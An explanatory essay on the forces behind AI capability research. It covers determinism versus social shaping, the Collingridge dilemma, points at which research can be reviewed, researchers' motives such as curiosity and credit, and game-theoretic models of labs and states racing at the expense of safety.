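# What drives AI capability research, and how far review norms can steer it

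## The question, and the points at which research can be steered

Capability research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more. It includes designing new training methods, gathering data, building computer clusters to train systems, and testing the trained systems on harder tasks. Research on making AI systems safe or explaining how they work has a different purpose, although one result can serve several purposes. Companies, universities and governments pay for capability research, and they disagree about whether anyone could slow or redirect it.

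On one view, the growth of AI capability is a deliberate social choice, in which a body answerable to the people affected knowingly decides whether or how fast to develop the technology. On the opposing view, nobody chooses, because curious and competing people in many countries will produce whatever they can, and a government that refuses will see the result arrive from abroad. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a version of this second view in September 2026, while AI companies were asking for someone to slow them down. "We can't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), because China would not. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The Politics of Inevitability* takes the opposite view, complaining that people talk about the AI market as a force of nature while particular actors are still shaping it.

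Bessent's remark is a claim about China's intentions, not about how technology develops, so it would no longer apply if China agreed to stop. Much of the talk of inevitability is like this, so it helps to ask what exactly the speaker thinks nobody can change.

### Motive, selection and choice

Three questions about AI capability research tend to get mixed up: why individuals do the work (motive), which pressures decide whose work survives (selection), and whether anyone could have decided otherwise (choice). The forum essay *What if we just didn't build AGI?* mixes all three when it lists the forces behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Its list includes fear of a military rival, the intellectual allure of the problem, and a cultural story in which progress is inevitable. The allure is a motive. Military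 rivalry is a selection pressure because it determines which projects get money, and the story about progress is an answer to the question of choice.

Curiosity, pay, and the wish for credit all motivate researchers. Under the priority rule, credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. These motives may have changed less than the field has. According to Keep the Future Human, an essay against building AGI, AI was largely an academic problem that people pursued out of curiosity until about five years ago, when some of the world's largest companies turned it into an engineering and product field and researchers lost control of it. The change is mostly in which kinds of curiosity-driven research get access to a computer cluster, since a researcher in a company laboratory may be just as curious as a professor was in 1995.

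Selection can also happen without anyone intending the outcome. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call one form of this a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit. They also cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers neglected it for decades, and no committee then chose it over the alternatives. Its revival in the 2010s owed much to the availability of chips that were good at parallel processing.

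None of this settles whether people can choose the direction of research. Medical researchers are presumably as curious as computer scientists, yet hospitals still require them to get permission before they experiment on patients. Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a firm or a scientist who holds back may only leave the work to someone else. That is a reason to doubt individual restraint, but it takes separate evidence to judge whether a legislature or a group of states could change the terms on which everybody competes.

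### Technological determinism and social shaping

Historians and sociologists argued about this long before the debate turned to AI. Technological determinism, as used here, is the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies have to adapt to it. A member of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, writing in ThePrint, describes the claim that AI is inevitable as the latest version of this view.

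Heilbroner (1967) made the classic case, in *Do Machines Make History?*, that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technology develops through a fixed order of stages that no society can skip. He offered three pieces of evidence. Separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Advances look gradual in retrospect, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists, Heilbroner thought, would be willing to predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He attributed the fixed order to two constraints, the stock of knowledge and the skill of the workshops. Building a steam engine requires understanding steam, but it also requires casting a large iron cylinder accurately enough for the piston to fit, which Watt and Boulton found hard. Heilbroner claimed only to have shown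 that the idea was plausible enough to investigate.

Social shaping is the contrary view that costs, states, armies and professional rewards influence which technologies people build and how they design them. *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) gives an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. The German chemical firm IG Farben and its predecessors learned to combine substances with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, making first ammonia, then wood alcohol, then petrol from coal. The American firm Du Pont took up the ammonia and wood alcohol processes but did not go on to petrol, even though the sequence looks natural. The German state wanted independence from foreign raw materials in wartime, while Du Pont worked in a very different environment.

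The example is evidence against a fixed path. It also shows that one abstention may achieve little, since one firm in one country had a reason to make petrol from coal and did so anyway.

MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that apparently identical inventions often differ in important ways on closer inspection. This weakens Heilbroner's evidence from simultaneous invention but doesn't invalidate it. For someone worried about AI, two different systems with the same dangerous ability may be similar enough to count as the same invention.

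Few scholars defend the extremes. Martin observes that it is hard to find a historian of technology who accepts strict determinism, in which technology causes social practice in a law-like way. Heilbroner himself conceded that social conditions affect whether a technology takes hold. Interchangeable parts were developed in France and then independently in England, but failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America mainly because the government supported them and because they were attractive where labour was expensive and there were no guilds. He concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular historical period, in which markets and science have released technical change while the means of public control remain rudimentary. On that reading, determinism describes a weakness of institutions, which people can in principle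 repair.

On the other side, MacKenzie and Wajcman also concede that in almost all the cases they know, no single force dominates the shaping of technology. They accept that competition forces technical change on firms that want to survive, and that the threat of war forces it on states. Institutions do not always have the effect their designers intend. Soviet managers were rewarded for meeting quarterly output targets, so any innovation that required retooling was a risk to them. Reformers in 1965 tied rewards more closely to profit, but planners still set prices. Old products that had become cheap to make were therefore the most profitable, and innovation slowed further.

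So social shaping supports the idea of deliberate choice less than it first appears to, because society can influence every part of a technology without anyone having decided that the technology should exist.

### The completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes a more careful claim about inevitability, called the technological completion conjecture. It says roughly that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities, so many different machines could provide the same one. Bostrom's reason is that even if people neglect one route to a capability, instruments and general understanding improve until either an indirect route opens or the neglected one becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

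Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A worldwide ban that held forever would be a counterexample of the second kind, because stopping a single field would not meet the "effectively cease" condition, which concerns scientific and technological effort as a whole. If Bostrom is right that neglected routes get easier, a ban has to withstand a growing number of potential violators.

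The conjecture leaves open when a capability arrives, in what order relative to others, under which laws, and whether anyone uses it. A toy calculation (not Bostrom's) illustrates the uncertainty about timing. Suppose that each year there is the same chance, *p*, that someone develops a given capability. The chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero whenever *p* is above zero, so the capability eventually arrives. But the average wait is 1/*p* years, which is ten years if *p* is 10% and a hundred if *p* is 1%. Two people can therefore both accept the conjecture and still differ by 90 years in how long they expect to wait.

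Borretti's *On Inevitability* points out that ignoring this leads to the fallacy of arguing from "it will happen eventually" to "we should build it today". Most proposals to steer research can work even if the conjecture is true, as long as institutions can influence *p* or safeguards arrive first.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that there is no good time for a society to intervene in a technology's development. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his reasoning. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology. By the time people can see those consequences, "control has become costly and slow".

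The difficulty is partly political and partly technical. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct control. On the technical side, MacKenzie and Wajcman draw on the economist Brian Arthur's argument that technologies improve through use, so an early lead, whatever its origin, can become a lasting one. They add that Arthur's critics doubt that a clearly inferior technology stays locked in for long when a better one exists.

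Collingridge saw other obstacles, which Genus and Stirling think his readers neglect. Competition narrows the options, because rivals try to perfect the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. Experts with a stake in the favoured technology shield it from criticism. Scale makes mistakes expensive. His signs of excessive scale were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He had nuclear power and the space shuttle in mind, but the largest AI data centres also fit the description well.

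Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct: many small units over a few huge ones, low fixed costs, several options kept open, and continual monitoring for error. He also thought that experience with a whole class of technologies could help people avoid big mistakes before they knew much about its newest member. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. Without an answer, it is hard to know which body should be making a deliberate social choice.

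Other critics object that he distinguished too simply between early and late, since knowledge and commitment both build up gradually. This objection is useful for research because a project passes through several stages at which somebody could review it.

### Five points of review, and a test

A review norm is an expectation, written or not, that someone examine research for its consequences before people fund it, do it, publish it or release its products. This examination can happen at five points, each controlled by different people.

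| Point | Decision | Who holds the power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Whether the work gets money, staff and computing power | Governments, companies, investors | The US military supported early semiconductor electronics when older valves were still better on most commercial criteria (MacKenzie and Wajcman) |
| Start | Whether a particular project may begin | Laboratory heads; for research on human subjects, an institutional review board (a committee whose approval is compulsory at universities and hospitals) | A board refuses permission for a psychology experiment |
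| Conduct | Whether to continue, change or halt work in progress | The team and its managers, sometimes an outside monitor | A monitoring committee recommends ending a drug trial early because patients are coming to harm |
| Publication | Whether and in what detail others learn the result | Authors, journal editors, conference reviewers | AI researchers post influential papers on preprint archives without peer review (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) |
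| Release | Whether outsiders may use the product | The developer, or a regulator where the law requires approval | A medicines agency refuses to license a drug |

The examples for start, conduct and release come from medicine and psychology, where committees and regulators independent of the research team have a recognised say. In AI, a single company can control all five points by paying for the computers, picking the projects, supervising them, deciding what to publish and putting the product on sale. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that even top universities have only a fraction of the computing resources of many corporations, which gives researchers in industry a practical advantage in setting the field's goals.

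Governments can intervene at any of these points, for example through a moratorium (an agreed or ordered halt to a kind of research), and they can also reverse earlier interventions. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order imposing basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies, then told officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

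A review at any point is effective if it changes what people study or build, not only what they write about it. Dropping an experiment, delaying a release or redesigning a system counts as such a change, but adding a paragraph on possible misuse and then releasing the same model does not. The arithmetic of waiting shows why delay counts.

The test can overstate the effect of review. If one laboratory abandons a project and a rival completes it a month later, the review has mainly changed who did the work. The test can also understate the effect, since researchers who expect a refusal may never propose the project, which leaves no record to count. Some real successes also fall outside the question. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief #187* offers the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 and a campaign in Santiago, Chile, as proof that people can refuse AI. The writers won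 limits on the use of AI in their trade, and the Chilean activists pushed Google into withdrawing plans that would have depleted local aquifers. Both efforts changed where and how companies use or house AI, but laboratories could go on studying what they had studied before.

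## Curiosity and credit as motives for research

In April 1954 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, testified before a board that was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. His accusers claimed that he had delayed the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. He told the board, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

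Robert Oppenheimer changed his mind about building the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, which unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build one. Its members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of working, but they objected because, in Oppenheimer's words, "we did not like the weapon". In an exchange that appears in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he admitted that he also signed an annex declaring that such a bomb "should never be produced". Then in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, who later fell out over the credit, found a workable design. Oppenheimer testified that once he saw how to do it, it was clear to him that "one had to at least make the thing".

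If curiosity explains the change, some of the best-informed people in the world dropped an ethical objection once the engineering no longer looked clumsy. But a workable design also showed that the Soviet Union could build the bomb. Oppenheimer said that with the later technical knowledge, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and would have recommended going ahead at full speed. The physicist Hans Bethe gave a similar account in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He had joined the work in 1950 hoping to prove the bomb impossible. He thought his attitude might have been different if the new idea had been available in 1949, because if such weapons were possible, America should have them first. Luis Alvarez had wanted the bomb since 1949, before anyone had a good design, and in the testimony printed by Time he said it was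 because he feared the Soviets would get there first.

Oppenheimer's testimony, the most famous evidence for curiosity, is therefore also evidence for rivalry, and nobody can separate the two motives by reading the transcript. It is weak evidence partly because he was defending his career, and a change of mind on technical grounds suited his defence. He was also guessing what a committee would have done with knowledge it did not have. He called that guess not very meaningful, and he doubted that all his colleagues would agree with him.

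Joseph Rotblat's 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* offers some corroboration, though it relies on one man's memory after forty years. Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, asked colleagues why they stayed. He recalled that their most frequent answer was scientific curiosity, the urge to find out whether the calculations were right.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make current AI systems possible, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He had stopped saying it by May 2023, when he left Google and began warning about AI in public, according to the New York Times. He may have adopted this justification after choosing his field, so it is weak evidence of why he chose neural networks in the 1970s. It does suggest that for years a leading scientist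 could offer curiosity as a sufficient reason for such work.

### Credit for being first

Someone who only wanted to know the answer could wait and read it in a rival's paper, so curiosity doesn't explain why researchers hurry. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that they hurry because of how science rewards them. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them and get recognition in return, and under the priority rule that recognition goes to whoever is first. Merton's evidence was the long record of priority disputes, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus. He thought vanity explained these disputes poorly, because modest people fought them too, as did bystanders with nothing to gain.

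The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) suggests that the rule can be good for science because it spreads people across projects. A simplified version of the model (with invented numbers) has nine scientists and two methods of solving a problem, of which at most one works. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 30% chance. If all nine ignore personal reward and back the likelier method, nobody tries B and the community succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose instead that each wants a reward of 100 that goes to whoever solves the problem first, and that everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win. With six people on A, each expects 0.6 × 100 ÷ 6 = 10. With three on B, each expects 0.3 × 100 ÷ 3 = 10. Nobody gains by switching, so self-interest keeps people on both methods and the community succeeds 90% of the time.

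Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defends the harsher part of the rule, that the runner-up gets almost nothing for the same work. He argues that society gets the full benefit of a discovery the first time, so a second discovery adds little. In his view, rewarding only the winner matches credit to what society gained, and it discourages people from joining a weak project that will probably duplicate a stronger one.

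Both defences assume that the discovery is worth having. The same incentives can cause a net loss when the discovery harms people outside the contest. Suppose five equally able groups can each spend 5 to pursue a result that is certain to arrive if anyone tries. The first group to finish earns 100, and the result does 200 of harm to outsiders. Each group has a one in five chance of winning, which is worth 20, so it expects to gain 15 and enters. Together the groups gain 75 and outsiders lose 200, a net loss of 125.

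| Groups taking part | What each group expects to gain | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | −125 |
| 4 | 20 | −120 |
| 3 | 28.3 | −115 |
| 2 | 45 | −110 |
| 1 | 95 | −105 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A group that withdraws alone loses 15 and raises the total by 5, the cost it no longer pays. Its chance of the prize passes to the other four groups. Outsiders benefit only when the last group leaves, and that group has the most to gain by staying. No group in the example is reckless or wishes anyone harm. Curiosity makes things worse, because a group that enjoys working on the problem would enter even for a smaller prize.

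### "If I do not, someone else will"

In the same New York Times interview, Hinton said he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The excuse is correct in the five-group example only because the example assumes that the result will arrive anyway. In real research, whether it is correct depends on how often several people are independently close to the same discovery.

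Scientists often make the same discovery independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922. Merton later examined 264, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and the rest more. He thought such lists understate how often this happens, since many scientists drop a project when they see that a rival has published. In a well-known case from AI, several people independently worked out backpropagation, the neural network training method that made Hinton famous, between 1970 and the mid-1980s.

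A list of duplicates can't show how many discoveries would have gone unmade. Derek de Solla Price tried to estimate this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. Some apples get several hands and some get none. The number of hands on an apple follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, which predicts three times as many double discoveries as triple ones. The ratio in Merton's list is close to that, at 3.5.

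The model gives a rough estimate of how replaceable a scientist is. If a discovery attracts on average *m* other people who would independently make it, the chance that nobody else does is e⁻ᵐ. When *m* is 1, that is 37%, so a scientist who refuses has better than a one in three chance of preventing the discovery, at least for a while. When *m* is 3, it falls to 5%. The excuse that someone else would make the discovery anyway is therefore much better in a crowded field. The next obvious improvement to a language model is in a crowded field, since several companies are working on much the same thing, but an unexpected idea may have few other people working toward it.

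Competitors can soon match even an unexpected idea. Bethe called Teller's breakthrough the kind of stroke of genius nobody can plan for, and Oppenheimer doubted that America would have had the hydrogen bomb by 1954 without the good ideas of 1951. Yet the Soviet Union tested a similar bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American test. Historians still argue about how much Soviet scientists learned from the American work, and if the answer is a lot, the Soviet bomb was a case of imitation. That matters for the excuse that a competitor would do the work anyway, because a group that goes first may create the competitor it was worried about.

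Even if somebody else really would do the work, withdrawing may still delay the result. If each of the five groups would take ten years on average working alone, with the same chance of success at every moment, the fastest of five would finish after two years on average and the fastest of four after two and a half. The delay benefits outsiders only if they can use the time. If they use those six months to prevent a tenth of the harm, they save 20, which is more than the 15 the group gave up.

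A refusal may also persuade others. In the example, the expected benefit to outsiders exceeds the 15 that a group gives up by leaving if the chance that the other four will follow is above 7.5%. I would not assume the chance is usually that high, because Rotblat left alone and Los Alamos carried on. But he had agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, and a refusal can hardly persuade people who don't hear about it.

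The moral objection doesn't depend on changing the outcome. Each member of a firing squad can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway, but we don't conclude that nobody killed him. In 1973, Bernard Williams gave an example closer to research. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams used the case to argue that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that considering only outcomes ignores this. Someone who cares only about outcomes won't be persuaded, and will probably advise George to take the job and work slowly.

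A group's excuse that another would take its place is a poor argument against collective limits. If the excuse is true of all five groups, that is a reason for a rule that binds them all.

### What researchers write and say

Testimony from famous physicists is weak evidence about thousands of computer scientists, whose own papers are a larger source. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented a quality of the work as desirable, more than 3,500 in all. They also graded how far each paper connected its project to a social need and noted whether it discussed possible harm.

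Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need. Another 17 named one without explaining the connection, 11 gave some explanation and 4 gave a rigorous one. Two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one of those discussed it. The papers that mentioned no harm included ones on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video. The papers praised performance (96% of them), the ability to generalise (89%) and novelty (77%).

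Two annotators independently graded 40% of the papers. Their agreement was substantial on societal need and on harm but only moderate on which values a paper expressed, so the exact percentages for values deserve less weight. The sample also predates the period when many conferences began asking authors to discuss broader impacts.

People write conference papers to get past reviewers, as Birhane and colleagues point out, so these figures show what authors think the field rewards more than whether they care about society. Someone who entered machine learning to cure disease would still put the accuracy figures first. The study is therefore better evidence about how papers are selected than about why people do research. One would expect the emphasis on novelty under the priority rule, although novelty matters in many academic fields. A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from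 Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), extends this kind of analysis to a wider range of abstracts, but leaves for future work whether the values expressed correlate with citations or funding.

Interviews give more direct evidence of motive. In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers at North American research universities, nine of them mainly in AI or related areas, about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 said that considering such consequences was important, but none did so proactively. Eighteen had already seen their own research have unintended effects, so lack of experience does not explain this.

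Their reasons were mostly about time and procedure. No step in a project called for the discussion, and stopping to have it would delay the next paper. One said that people want to "keep going" to get the results, which could reflect curiosity, ambition or both. Some relied on their institutional review board, although US rules require such boards to assess risks to a study's participants and bar them from considering its effects on society. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. One language researcher made a version of the replaceability argument, saying that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale probably wouldn't have used his group's model. He had also worked on a computer vision project that made spying easier for the US National Security Agency, which he said was "kind of why they were funding us".

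Three of the 20 researchers had dropped a project or an idea after running into unintended consequences, and a student described an adviser who turned down a proposal because it could be misused. These informal reviews changed what people studied without a committee, but they depended on having the right adviser or encountering a problem at the right time. The sample is small and consists of academics in applied fields, so a company laboratory may work quite differently.

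A survey of AI experts found a similar mix of concern in principle and doubt in practice. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want the people closest to it to pay attention.

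The survey's response rate was about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. The 77% is therefore probably too high for the field as a whole. Even if it were exact, it would measure an opinion about what researchers should worry about, which people can hold without acting on it. Neither the survey nor the interviews asked people why they had joined an AI company, so the evidence on how much curiosity, pay, credit and a belief that the work will do good each matter there is still largely anecdotal.

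Still, most researchers in the interviews and the survey agree that harm matters, so it is less likely that they carry on because they have never been told so. Changing the schedule or the rewards would therefore probably do more than further persuasion. Do and colleagues propose that computer science conferences publish reports on projects that researchers altered or cancelled after discovering a likely harm, so that stopping would also earn some credit. In the five-group example, the first group would leave for credit worth slightly more than 15, but the last would need more than 95 because it would have no competitors left for the prize.

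## Competition between laboratories and between states

The five groups in the last example could choose only whether to enter a contest. Real competitors also choose how carefully to work, and they can often finish sooner by testing less. Racing here means cutting time or care to finish before a rival. Nobody has good measurements of how much care AI developers give up by racing, so most of the argument rests on mathematical models. These models can't be used to measure how dangerous the competition is, because the modelers pick the numbers, but they help us work out what the danger depends on.

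### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

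Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Without this information, all the teams face the same decision, so we can look for a safety level that no team would want to change as long as the others keep to it (a Nash equilibrium).

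Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the rival's AI also works with probability *s*. The difference is *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

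*s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

If two teams both choose a safety level of 0.5, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that drops to 0.4 wins 59.5% of the time but expects only 0.238, and one that rises to 0.6 wins 40.5% of the time and expects 0.243. Both would be better off at full safety, where each expects 0.5, but they can't stay there because a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would expect 0.536.

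This result depends on the assumption that precautions always slow a team down and never help it win. That is doubtful for ordinary products, since customers avoid software that embarrasses them. The result also depends on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, two bitter enemies choose full safety because neither can gain much by being careless. Assuming *e* = 1 is also extreme, since few people at an AI company would publicly call a competitor's safe and useful product as bad as a catastrophe, although some people say something similar about a rival state.

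### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that competitors behave less sensibly when they know where they stand. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise. When every team knows every capability, the result depends on the best team's lead over the second, Δ. To draw level, the second team must choose a safety level Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Overtaking is then worth *s* − Δ to the second team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it stops trying once *s* falls to Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

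Applying their formulas with μ = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals', but once they know their own, telling them about their rivals can help. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's reason is that public knowledge stops a team from starting a dangerous race in the mistaken belief that it is behind. According to the abstract of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a journal article on the same model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, and the danger comes from states that learn they are close.

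Teams in these models also choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to a rival's recklessness or reward its restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the most capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment.

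In this model, the firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, they slow down out of self-interest. The leader builds a lead of a chosen size, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing (deliberately slowing down so that safety can keep up) are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its best systems until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive.

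Whether openness is dangerous depends largely on whether rivals can respond to what they learn. AI companies release new models every few months and change their plans often, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption than to a single irrevocable choice. But Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that the firms know how far safety research has got. If one firm's managers think their system is safe and the other firm's managers disagree, the two firms may not agree on when to stop.

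The firms' self-interest also sets a low standard for safety. In a simplified case with a constant risk, suppose each firm's profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and safety research advances at half of top speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both pace. The two firms are better off pacing together only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year, because they count only their own lost profits, not other people's losses.

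### The number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask what happens when firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

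In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A simple example with invented numbers and a fixed risk shows how this works. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that there is a 30% chance of disaster, and that every firm loses 50 in a disaster. Ten equal competitors each expect 0.7 × 100 ÷ 10 = 7 from the chance of winning and −15 from the risk of disaster, a total of −8. A firm that quits while the other nine carry on expects −15, so none wants to leave, even though all ten would rather that nobody had started. With four firms or fewer, each expects to come out ahead.

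In the previous section's example, the harm fell on outsiders, so a rule had to protect them from the competitors. Here a rule would also protect the competitors from each other. Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may therefore support regulation in their own interest. The rules they support aren't necessarily good ones, however, and Fudenberg and Koh note the complaint that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

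The usual proposal to limit computing power looks less reliable in the Chicago model. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. Below it, extra resources may lower the risk, because each firm can spend more on safety without falling behind. These results assume that being first is very valuable. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition may lead firms to rush out a product, but may also lead them to wait for a rival to release first so they can learn from its mistakes.

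The Chicago economists think one company can help by credibly committing to more caution, since its competitors should then slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that rivals slow down, but only partially, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. Gan models three laboratories during the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Making every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to 53.6%.

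Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and the 18 months and the 75% come from someone else's worked example. The estimate of how much competition matters also depends partly on Gan's assumption that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger explain less than a tenth of that speed, so Gan attributes the rest to the prize for being first. If managers don't believe the danger is that high, they would race just as fast with much less competitive pressure.

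Gan concludes that publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the laboratories to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. By contrast, telling rivals how strong one is while keeping the methods secret raised the risk in most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied. Real publication is slower and less complete than Gan's ideal, and it helps people outside the agreement.

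### Two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply similar reasoning to states. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first, and it gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first.

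Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If it is less than *c*, mutual restraint is also stable. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2 (invented numbers), the extra reward is 24. One country's payoffs are then:

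| Shared cost | Its own choice | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal pace | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| 30 | Normal pace | 60 | 6 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 54 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 30, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But holding back is worthwhile only if a country is more than 80% sure that the other will too, since it loses 24 if left behind and gains only 6 if both hold back. Fear of AGI is therefore not enough to stop countries from accelerating, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that they also need ways to verify each other's actions.

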